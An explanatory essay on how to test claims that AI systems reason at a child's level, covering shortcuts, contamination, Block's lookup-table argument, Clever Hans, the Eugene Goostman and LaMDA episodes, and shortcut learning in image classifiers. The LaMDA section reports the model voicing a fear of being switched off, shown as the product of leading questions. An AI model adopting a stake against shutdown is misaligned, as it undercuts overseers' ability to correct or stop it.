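# Testing claims that an AI reasons at a child's level: pattern recognition, understanding and the evidence that separates them

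## What it means to say that a machine reasons like a child

Companies, research teams and journalists often announce, after a demonstration or test, that an AI system has the understanding or reasoning of a child of a certain age. People made similar claims before computers existed, including about a horse called Clever Hans in 1904. Today most such claims concern language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to answer questions, or vision-language models, which also take images as input.

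Saying that a machine reasons like a five-year-old suggests more than that it matched five-year-olds on a test. Anyone who has met a five-year-old knows roughly what else a child of that age can do, and will tend to assume that the machine can do it too. Whether that assumption is justified depends on what the claim meant and on whether the test could distinguish a system that reasons from one that only recognises patterns.

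### Three claims in one phrase

In the weakest sense, an AI reasons at a "child's level" if it gets as many items right on some test as the average child of a given age. A stronger claim is that it makes the same errors as children on the same items. The strongest claim is that it reaches its answers by the same method as children.

A program can match children's scores on a test without reasoning as they do. In an invented example, a psychologist draws forty pictures of toy blocks piled in a single column and asks five-year-olds whether each column will fall or stand. The children look at how each block sits on the one beneath. They get thirty right on average, and nearly all their mistakes are on pictures where a block hangs only slightly too far over the edge. An engineer then runs a program on the same pictures. The program measures only the column's height and answers "will fall" above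 a certain height and "will stand" below it. Thirty of the pictures show either a tall column that would fall or a short one that would stand, so the program also gets thirty right.

The program gets the same score as a five-year-old but makes different mistakes. It gets short columns wrong when a block hangs far out over the edge, which almost any of the children would have got right, and it also gets tall, perfectly aligned columns wrong. Its method differs from the children's too, since no step in the program concerns how the blocks rest on each other.

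Matching errors would not show that a program uses the same method as the children either. Another program might calculate exactly where the weight of the blocks lies, but from a blurred copy of each picture. It would miss the slight overhangs, as the children do, but because the blur hid them.

Psychologists can usually infer an ability from a test score because they know a good deal about how people produce answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that this knowledge does not carry over to machines, because a person may do well on a test by using the ability in question, while a model may do equally well by using memorised patterns of words that tend to go with the right answers. In the abstract of a December 2025 talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wrote that current systems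 have exceeded human scores on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle in unhumanlike ways on real tasks that need those abilities.

### The terms, with a column of blocks

Category recognition means assigning an input to a known class based on features that usually go with that class. The height program does this by putting tall columns in one class and short ones in the other. Reasoning means reaching an answer by applying relations or rules to the case at hand, so that the answer changes correctly when the relevant facts change. The rule for a column of blocks is that, at every level, the centre of mass of all the blocks above must lie over the surface that supports them. If the top block of a short, neat column is moved two-thirds of the way off its support, the right answer changes from "stand" to "fall". A system that applies the rule changes its answer too, but the height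 program does not, because the column's height is the same.

Researchers disagree about how deep this division goes. Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team built a test of abstraction and prediction for language models, described two schools in an interview, Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). One holds that the models only repeat what they have read, and the other that pattern matching with enough data becomes general intelligence. Zenil had placed himself in the middle and now thinks the second school is "more right" than he once believed. Yet the models did poorly on his own test as he made problems of the same type harder, and he concluded that they were patching together things they had seen before. His two opinions are compatible because "pattern" is a broad term. A system that learned to pick out overhangs from thousands of pictures might change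 its answers on new columns just as the rule requires, so it is useful to ask which changes its answers follow.

Height in the example is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the test items but is not what the test is meant to measure. Real tests contain shortcuts too. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner must get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. The model has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. But texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so word statistics alone favour the right answer. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that in 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues garbled the sentences until people could not be expected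 to answer. They gave them to RoBERTa, a language model that had scored above 80 percent on the original challenge in some cases. It still got at least 60 percent right, where guessing yields 50.

Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is what it can do under suitable conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the distinction to machines, defining performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or knows the material but panics and does badly. The height program performs like a five-year-old but has no competence at judging balance. Another program might have that competence but score worse because the pictures are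 too dark for it or it cannot produce answers in the required format.

The forty-picture test also lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Even if the psychologist had called it a test of intuitive physics, anyone with a ruler could still earn three-quarters of the marks. Mitchell has made the same complaint about benchmarks, the standard sets of items on which developers compare models. She points out that a model that beats people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not necessarily better than they are at that ability.

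Contamination, finally, is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the psychologist had put the forty pictures and their answers online, a model trained on that website could have got all forty right by recall. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report that GPT-4's training data included parts of two benchmarks. Outsiders often cannot check for contamination because companies keep much of their training data private.

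### Three views of understanding

Suppose a program gets all forty pictures right, and forty new ones. For Mitchell, whether it understands why columns fall depends on how it then handles new situations. She told a scientific meeting, covered in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation." People do this, she says, using concepts, which are mental models of categories, situations and events that let them infer causes and predict the results of actions in circumstances they have never met. This account defines understanding by what it enables, as a grasp of a concept that supports correct answers in new situations, so an experimenter can test for it by supplying such situations.

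The philosopher Ned Block thinks that no amount of right behaviour is enough to make something intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. He does not require the processing to be human. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor to count as intelligent. He admits he cannot say what the richer kinds have in common, beyond a guess that it involves abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

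Others, in a tradition that goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper, disagree with Block and hold that a sufficiently wide range of behaviour is all the evidence there can be. Turing thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that Turing himself claimed only that we have good grounds to suppose a machine has intelligence of our kind if it can carry on such a conversation. He also allowed that some intelligent things cannot converse at all.

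In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) says that Block's side treats intelligence like a cold, where a person can have the cough without the germ, while Turing's defenders treat it like fluency in Italian. On their view, somebody who has talked for an hour in perfect Italian cannot be faking fluency, because being fluent means being able to talk like that.

Researchers can check whether a program's answers about blocks change correctly without deciding whether the program has experiences.

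### Block's lookup table

Block's argument against the behavioural view runs as follows.

1. The view under attack, in its best form, is that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be.
2. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. The set of all conversations that fit into an hour is therefore very large but finite.
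3. A big team of clever programmers, with a long time and a large grant, could in principle list every conversation in that set in which one party's replies are sensible. To be convincing they might answer throughout as one definite person would, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
4. A simple machine stores the list. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, takes one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It goes on like this for the hour.
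5. The machine has a sensible reply to everything, so the view in step 1 makes it intelligent. But all it does is search a list. It has, Block says, "the intelligence of a toaster", and whatever cleverness appears in the replies belongs to the programmers.
6. So a capacity for sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence. How the system produces them matters too.

Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that he has merely redefined the word. A player called Jones takes on two grandmasters at once and plays each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns the trick stops thinking Jones is a genius, and nobody would say they had changed the meaning of "genius".

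An obvious objection is that the table could never exist, and Block himself estimates how many conversations it would have to hold. He starts with 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred per conversation. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why the size might matter in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A program that held the same conversation and was small enough to build would have to produce replies that nobody had stored. Critics of thought experiments like Block's say we could explain how it was so compact only by supposing that it contains abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it as a theory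 of minds.

Block answers that the table's size doesn't affect his argument. The behavioural view is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single logically possible counterexample refutes it. A defender who adds the condition that the replies must not come from a giant table has conceded the point, because that condition concerns what goes on inside the machine.

Shieber accepts the argument's logic but denies that it has practical consequences. He estimated that a lookup table filling the entire universe would run out in under a minute of conversation, so a long enough run of sensible replies is evidence that the machine is not using a table. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) instead questions whether such a table would have only the intelligence of a toaster. An automatic procedure might turn a working computer model of a mind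 into an equivalent table, without programmers inventing the replies, and it is unclear why that table would lack whatever intelligence the model had.

I find Shieber's reply stronger for anyone testing a real system, because nobody suspects a real system of holding the complete table. People suspect something smaller, like the hybrid Block himself mentions, which combines a modest stock of stored conversations with a set of verbal tricks and might do as well as most people would.

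Work on multiplication with GPT-3 and GPT-4, models now several generations old, shows what such a mixture can look like. Nouha Dziri and colleagues, whose study Ananya describes, found that the models multiplied one- and two-digit numbers perfectly but almost always got four- and five-digit ones wrong. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on a great many worked problems. It became nearly perfect on problems it had trained on but did poorly on others, and some of its correct final answers came with wrong intermediate steps. Covering every product of two five-digit numbers would have taken about 8.1 billion examples and cost more than $12 million. Even Millière and Rathkopf, who defend language models, say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, while one that had learned a general method would be, however different that method was from ours.

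The surviving part of Block's argument is that no finite set of right answers excludes every rival explanation. Forty correct labels could come from a program that weighs up the balance of each column or from a stored list of forty labels. Testing with new pictures rules out the list, and including short columns that fall and tall ones that stand rules out a program that judges by height alone. A sceptic can always propose another rule that fits, but each has to be more contrived than the last, and the examiner can test any that seem likely.

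Shieber calculates how quickly the doubt can shrink as the number of questions grows. Suppose a system has a general ability if it would answer more than half of all possible questions correctly, and the examiner passes it only if it gets more than three-quarters of a random sample right. For a sample of *k* questions, the chance of passing a system that lacks the ability is below e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred questions and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand.

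The word "random" matters most here. If tall columns fall and short ones stand in every picture in the examiner's collection, the program that judges by height will pass on a thousand of them as easily as on forty. A larger sample makes a lucky pass less likely, but it doesn't expose a shortcut that works throughout the collection.

### Crediting too much and too little

An evaluator can credit a system with an ability it lacks or deny it one it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first error anthropomorphism and the second anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who used it for the refusal to see humanlike capacities in other animals.

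Crediting a machine with more ability than it has can be dangerous. Neural networks had come close to human ability at reading road signs, but Science News recounts that a few small stickers on a stop sign made one of them output "Speed Limit 80". If a carmaker took high scores on clean photographs as proof that a network could read signs, its cars might speed up at a junction where they should stop.

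Claims that a model lacks an ability usually start from a failed test, but many failures have causes outside that ability. In one comparison, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models did as well as the people or better when Andrew Lampinen gave them a few worked examples. The format of the question also matters. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Asking the model which sentence is better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigns the higher probability. Newer models can also fail a problem when they must answer at once but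 solve it when they can generate more intermediate text first.

A double standard can make this worse. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. An evaluator with this habit expects near-perfect accuracy from a network but attributes the same mistakes in people to tiredness or inattention.

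The harm from wrongly denying that a model has an ability is clearest when the ability is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer systems, allows it only short answers, and reports that it cannot. The developer then releases the model without the safeguards that a correct result would have called for, and the first person to give it more time discovers that it can break into systems.

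## Demonstrations before an audience: Clever Hans and two chatbots

In the summer of 1904, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten showed his horse, Hans, to visitors almost every day in a courtyard in the north of Berlin, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping with his right forefoot, and shook his head for "no" and for zero. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) lists what the horse seemed able to do. He added two-fifths and a half by tapping nine and then ten, gave the factors of 28, told the time, and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced educators placed him at about the stage of a child of 13 or 14. They judged from exhibitions, not from a test that schoolchildren had also taken.

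### What honest observers could not see

The obvious suspicion was fraud, and a commission of thirteen men met on 11 and 12 September 1904 to look for it. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo, a specialist in the physiology of the senses, and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while Busch watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. Their report ruled out tricks, meaning intentional help from the questioner, and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people concluded that the commission had declared the horse able to think, but Stumpf protested that it had not tried to answer that question.

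The commission was probably right that von Osten was honest. He later turned down a vaudeville company's offer of at least 30,000 marks a month. The African explorer Schillings had also come to the courtyard as a sceptic, learned to put the questions himself, and got right answers while von Osten was away. But ruling out fraud does not prove that the horse could think, because even an honest questioner may signal the answer without knowing it.

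The observers missed von Osten's movements because they were looking for the kinds of signal that trainers use, which were far larger, and because he walked about while Hans tapped. Stumpf admitted that he had not expected movements at all, since he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager missed. He thought that any signal might be a faint whisper through the nose. After Stumpf published the explanation in December, visitors who had learned from Schillings which movements to expect still regularly left the courtyard insisting that there were none.

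The commission did run a few trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer. Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten then came in and asked for a sum that used it. In five such trials, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that some bystanders still had the number in mind and that Hans was responding to one of them.

### Taking the answer away from the questioner

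Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the proper experiments that October and November, mostly inside a canvas tent in the courtyard. He made friends with the horse first, because Hans reliably answered almost no one except von Osten and Schillings.

If Hans could calculate, it should not matter whether anybody else knew the answer. Pfungst tested this by holding up cards with numerals on them. On some trials nobody present could see the number, and on others the questioner knew it. He alternated the two kinds of trial so that the horse's tiredness or nerves could not explain a difference between them.

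Hans was right in 98 percent of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number and in 8 percent of the 49 in which nobody did. In one series von Osten himself asked the questions:

| Number on the card | Taps when nobody knew it | Taps when von Osten knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |

All the wrong answers are too high. Hans kept tapping until the questioner moved, and a questioner who did not know the number had no reason to move at any particular tap. The errors also depended on who was asking. Von Osten, who concentrated hard, usually got very high numbers in such trials, while less attentive questioners soon shifted a little and got two, three or four.

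Tests in other subjects gave the same result. In one test of addition, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the questioners knew the total. Pfungst also asked him to spell three words. Pfungst knew the positions of only two letters in the table, "a" and "s", and those were the only letters Hans got right. In a calendar test, Hans named the correct weekday for four dates out of fourteen. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to have known the days for those four, so the answer had to be kept from everyone nearby, not just the questioner.

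### Blinders

These trials showed that Hans needed something from the people around him, and Pfungst set out to discover which sense the horse was using. He tested sight first, fitting Hans with large blinders and having the questioner stand on the horse's right, where Hans could hear him but not see him. The questioner then stepped forward into view and repeated the problem. Hans strained so violently to look round the blinders that the experimenters could not always tell whether he had seen the questioner, and Pfungst counted those uncertain trials separately.

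| Could Hans see the questioner? | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No | 35 | 6% |
| Undecided | 11 | 18% |
| Yes | 56 | 89% |

Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort cannot explain the difference.

An earlier set of blinders, which von Osten had altered, was too small. In 39 of the 108 trials with them, it was unclear whether Hans could see, and he answered 72 percent of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. Counted this way, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, and von Osten could conclude that sight had nothing to do with the horse's answers.

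Von Osten also ran an experiment that looked quite rigorous. He believed that Hans could hear questions that people asked only in their heads. To prove it, he blocked the supposed sound with a placard in front of his own mouth or lined ear-muffs on the horse, and Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong. With the sound unblocked, Hans got all 28 right. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound blocked, and did just as well when the questioner had not even thought the question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion: von Osten expected Hans to fail when the sound was blocked, and this changed how he behaved in front of the horse.

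### Finding the cue and giving it on purpose

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number von Osten expected, his head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst later took the horse's place in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of movement. The movement was seldom as large as a millimetre, and only a few people noticed they had made it.

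The jerk of the questioner's head might have been only a response to seeing the horse stop, so two observers timed which came first. They started stop-watches together, and one stopped his watch when the head moved, the other when the horse began to draw back his foot. When Schillings and Pfungst were the questioners, the head nearly always moved first. The results for von Osten were much less clear. In Stumpf's first eight measurements, the horse moved first every time. In his next 27, the head moved first in 48 percent, the horse moved first in 22 percent, and the two moved simultaneously in the rest. Pfungst thought the observers had just needed practice with such tiny movements. That is plausible, but these measurements alone would not have convinced a determined opponent.

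Pfungst's book describes him repeatedly producing the cue on purpose to make Hans answer wrongly, though some later critics say he never took this decisive step. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four, did not move until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. He reports 26 trials of this kind with similar results. Lowering his head slightly while standing upright started the tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he suddenly bent further forward halfway through a count of twenty, Hans sped up in 31 of 34 trials. Admirers had taken the faster tapping for large numbers as a sign that Hans knew he had a long way to go.

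The control extended to the horse's other answers. Hans could be made to answer both "yes" and "no" to the same question, and to look at the ground when someone asked where his head was. Moving the jerk to the wrong place changed his answer, so the jerk was causing his answers and not merely accompanying right ones.

Hans used the questioner's posture as a shortcut, since it indicated the right answer whenever the questioner knew it. Engineers now use the horse's name for image classifiers that rely on similar accidental correlations. Hans's real ability was seeing very small movements, which he did far better than the people watching him.

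### Excuses and remembered successes

Hans's admirers had noticed that he tended to fail when the questioner did not know the answer. They said Hans was sensitive enough to perceive the questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him. At other times they said Hans was stubborn or tired. When Hans insisted that two and two made three, an authority on education saw a sign of independence "which might also be called humor".

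If people accept all of these excuses, no answer can count against the horse's ability to calculate, because they can attribute every wrong one to his personality. The excuse about respect is the most damaging, because it explains away in advance any failure in the one kind of trial that can separate calculating from following a cue.

We can test such an excuse by asking what else would happen if it were true. In the card trials, Hans would have had to lose respect for von Osten at one question, regain it at the next, then lose it again. In the spelling test, he would have had to respect Pfungst for "a" and "s" but not for any other letter. He should also have obeyed a well-informed questioner he could hear but not see, but he almost never did when he wore the large blinders.

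Hans's admirers also pointed to times when the horse was right and the questioner wrong. Count zu Castell asked Hans for the date on 8 September, believing it to be the 7th, and Hans tapped eight. Pfungst could find records of only seven such cases, though people thought they were common, and a great many in which Hans was wrong. He suggested that the questioner's attention had lapsed, so that the movement that made Hans stop came a tap or two late and Hans reached the right number by luck. He was sure of this for two cases of his own and thought it very probable for two others, including Castell's. He conceded that the records of the remaining three were too thin for him to explain them.

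Von Osten never accepted the result. The first failures with the blinders astonished him, and he raged at the horse, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as before. He then forbade further experiments. Stumpf anticipated the objection that the tests had spoiled the horse's ability to think, pointing out that Hans was still solving decimal fractions for his master as well as ever.

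### Eugene Goostman, aged 13

On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. According to The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight*, thirty judges exchanged messages with five chatbots and 25 people and tried to tell which were human. One of the chatbots, by Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy called Eugene Goostman. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that it convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats.

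In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the organisers announced the first pass in the test's history and called the winner a "computer programme". The version on Phys.org, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called it a "supercomputer".

The organisers claimed only that judges had taken the program for a boy, not that it reasoned like one. But the boy's age mattered a great deal because it changed what the judges would forgive. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports the criticism that the persona masked odd responses. Veselov had openly explained the design, saying that a boy of 13 can claim to know anything and nobody is surprised that he doesn't know everything. Scott Aaronson chatted with a version of the program that month and asked how many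 legs a camel has. It replied that the number was somewhere between two and four, perhaps three. This would sound very strange from an adult, but a judge who believes he is talking to a cheeky teenager writing in a foreign language can take it as a joke.

Some invented numbers show how much this helps the program. Suppose it gives a nonsensical reply to half of all awkward questions, and a typical adult does so for one in a hundred. The program is then fifty times as likely as the adult to give such a reply. If a bored foreign teenager would do so for one in five, the program is only two and a half times as likely as the teenager. A nonsensical reply is then much weaker evidence that it came from a program, even though the program has not improved.

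The pass mark was also generous. The organisers set it at 30 percent, so the program could pass by convincing nine of the thirty judges that it was human. The figure comes from Turing's 1950 paper, where he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Turing did not present this forecast as a definition of success. In the original game, as The Conversation describes it, the machine had to cause as many wrong guesses as a human player did.

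Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading, expected people to object that other programs had already passed. Zeus News' *What OS offers Eugene?* quotes him conceding that similar competitions had used Turing's name. Wikinews' *Turing test beaten by Russian chatterbot* gives the organisers' defence that a true Turing test does not set the questions or topics beforehand, and that theirs had not. This is a fair reason to prefer their contest to one with set topics, but the program could still use its persona, a 13-year-old boy, to dodge any question. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London was among the AI researchers who disputed that the program had passed.

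### LaMDA, aged seven or eight

LaMDA, a language model that Google built for conversation, was far more capable than Goostman, and nobody had designed it to play a child. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing it for discriminatory language, told Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post* that if he had not known what it was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics. He believed that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own, which is a different claim from saying that it could reason.

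Lemoine's public evidence was a long interview that he and a colleague conducted with LaMDA. Its answers included a stated fear of being switched off, an interpretation of *Les Misérables* and an invented fable about animals. Lemoine said they had combined several sessions and edited some of their own questions for readability, but never LaMDA's answers.

His questions mattered more than his editing. Early in the interview he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A language model produces text that fits the text before it, so a question like this supplies much of the answer. The wording was the cue, as the questioner's head movements were for Hans.

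One of LaMDA's replies was that spending time with friends and family made it happy, although it had no family. Lemoine himself pointed out that it described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, and asked why. The reply was that it was trying to empathise. Whether readers find that touching or just another plausible sentence depends on whether they already think of a lonely child. The phrase "who happened to know physics" similarly lets readers fit any answer to their picture of a child, because they can attribute gaps in the model's knowledge to its being seven and anything more advanced to its being gifted.

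Tiku asked the model herself whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It answered no and described itself as a dialogue agent. Lemoine replied that she had never treated it like a person, so it had thought she wanted a robot. Like the excuse about Hans's lost respect, this blames the questioner for an unwelcome answer. But if he was right that LaMDA claimed to be a person for people who treated it as one and denied it for others, neither answer was much evidence of what it was.

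Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence did not support him. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July. Lemoine, who was also a priest, answered that his belief was religious and that no accepted scientific test of sentience existed. He was right that there was no such test, but its absence leaves the question open for both sides and does not make a transcript evidence of sentience.

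The effect of the leading question was easy to test without deciding whether the chatbot was sentient. In June 2022, shortly after the *Washington Post* story appeared, the writer Janelle Shane gave GPT-3, a comparable model from OpenAI, a version of Lemoine's opening with "squirrel" in place of "sentient". GPT-3 produced answers agreeing that it was a squirrel and describing its life as one.

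## Image classifiers: recognising a category and judging a relation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "car". It may label thousands of horses correctly by using something in the pictures other than the horse, much as Clever Hans used cues from his questioner.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the results to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Most of the older networks described here are convolutional, which means they slide small sets of weights, called filters, across the picture to detect local patterns such as edges.

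The weights start out random, and training adjusts them as follows.

1. The network processes a photograph that a person has already labelled.
2. A formula turns the gap between the network's scores and the correct label into a single number, the error.
3. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
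4. The program repeats this with other photographs, often millions of times.

The network gets only the pixels and the label. If every horse in the collection stands on grass, a network that responds to grass has as low an error as one that responds to horses, and nothing in these steps favours the second.

Engineers usually check a classifier on photographs kept out of training, but these come from the same collection and show the same grass. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* describes this problem in programs that were meant to identify the mutations that drive cancer but had learned to recognise the genes instead.

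### The tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical method. Both had excellent test scores on categories that included horses.

The researchers then made heat maps of individual decisions. They started with the score for "horse" and worked backwards through the classifier, dividing the score among the pixels so that the shares added up to the whole. They then coloured each pixel by its share. The neural network's score came from the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's score came mostly from the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such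 a tag. Nobody had noticed, as people rarely look through ten thousand photographs one by one.

A heat map shows which pixels contributed to a score, but altering those pixels tests their effect more directly. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed. They also pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled "car", and the classifier then labelled it "horse". Pfungst had tested Hans in a similar way, by moving his head at the wrong tap.

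The tag could not explain how the classifier recognised the other four-fifths of the horse pictures. To find out what else it used, the researchers had a program sort its heat maps into groups. Some groups highlighted the tag, another the horse and rider, and another wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The neural network also used a shortcut. The software had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. People had earlier looked through its heat maps for all twenty categories and missed this.

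Such shortcuts are still common. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists medical imaging models whose answers depend on hospital identifiers and properties of the scanner. But even a classifier that responded only to the horse would just be recognising a category.

### Why no feature marks "same"

The same-different task requires a network to judge a relation, namely whether two shapes in a picture are identical. Matthew Ricci, then at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that this is the simplest question about an image that does not depend on its features. A picture of two blue triangles and a picture of two red circles both count as "same", though they have no colour or shape in common.

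Adding up evidence from each shape separately cannot show whether two shapes match. Suppose each picture has one shape on the left and one on the right, and the only shapes are circles and triangles. On the left, a circle adds *a* to the score for "same" and a triangle adds *b*. On the right, a circle adds *c* and a triangle adds *d*. The two pictures with matching shapes then score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two with different shapes score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs of scores add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the matching pictures cannot both score higher than both of the others, whatever the four numbers are.

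A network with several layers can get round this by learning which combinations count as "same". But if it has learned only "circle with circle" and "triangle with triangle", it has no basis for judging two stars. A child who knows what "same" means can apply it to stars without further teaching, so a good test uses shapes that were not in the network's training data.

Engineers can also do the comparing for the network. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a system that learned many same-different problems from only twenty training images. Its designers first put the images through a mathematical transform that turns repeated patterns into peaks. This gave "same" a visible feature, but only because the designers had chosen a transform that finds repetition.

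### The networks of 2018

*Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that networks struggled to judge whether shapes are the same. The team trained nine convolutional networks of different sizes on each of 23 existing problems that use simple black outlines, and kept the best result for each problem. Some problems involve judging whether shapes are the same, and others involve judging position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. The networks did consistently worse on the same-different problems, and on some of these even the best network did hardly better than guessing.

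The two kinds of problem used different pictures, which might have explained the difference in results. The team's second experiment ruled this out by using the same pictures for both. Each picture contained small square patterns of black and white cells. In one version of the task, the network had to classify the pictures by whether any two patterns matched, and in the other, by whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other.

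The network learned the position question immediately in every run and soon got nearly everything right. Matching was much harder, especially in large pictures. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs stayed at chance, even after 20 million training images.

Making the patterns themselves larger, however, did no harm. There are only 512 possible patterns of three cells by three, but more than 500 trillion of seven by seven, so a network that memorised patterns should have done far worse with the larger ones. Enlarging the picture does not change the patterns but gives them more possible positions. Ricci and colleagues therefore suggested that the network learned "subtraction templates", filters that add up the brightness in one region and subtract the brightness in another, so that identical patterns cancel out. Each template works for only one arrangement of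 the two patterns, and a large picture allows a huge number of them.

They inferred this from which changes hurt the network's performance, without inspecting its filters. Their account does not explain why adding more patterns to a picture also lowered accuracy. In related experiments, networks that received each item through a separate channel did not have this trouble, which suggests the hard part was separating the picture into two objects rather than comparing them.

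People found the task much easier. In one of the 23 problems, the second shape is a mirror image of the first. People needed about six examples to learn this rule, while the best network was still close to chance after a million. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018), the team's journal paper, adds that birds, rodents and even insects recognise such relations without effort.

### Networks that learned the relation

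Others took these results to mean that networks which pass information straight from input to output cannot learn "same" at all. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, published in 2021, criticised how widely researchers had repeated this broader claim. Another team had already cast doubt on it in 2019 with networks that scored more than 95 percent on four of the same-different problems, including the mirror-image one, as *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* recounts. These networks had first learned to label ordinary photographs and then trained on 400,000 pictures for the new task.

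It was still unclear whether such networks had learned "same" in general or only for one style of drawing. Puebla and Bowers tested this in 2022. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that the networks' accuracy dropped sharply when the test pictures looked very different from the training pictures.

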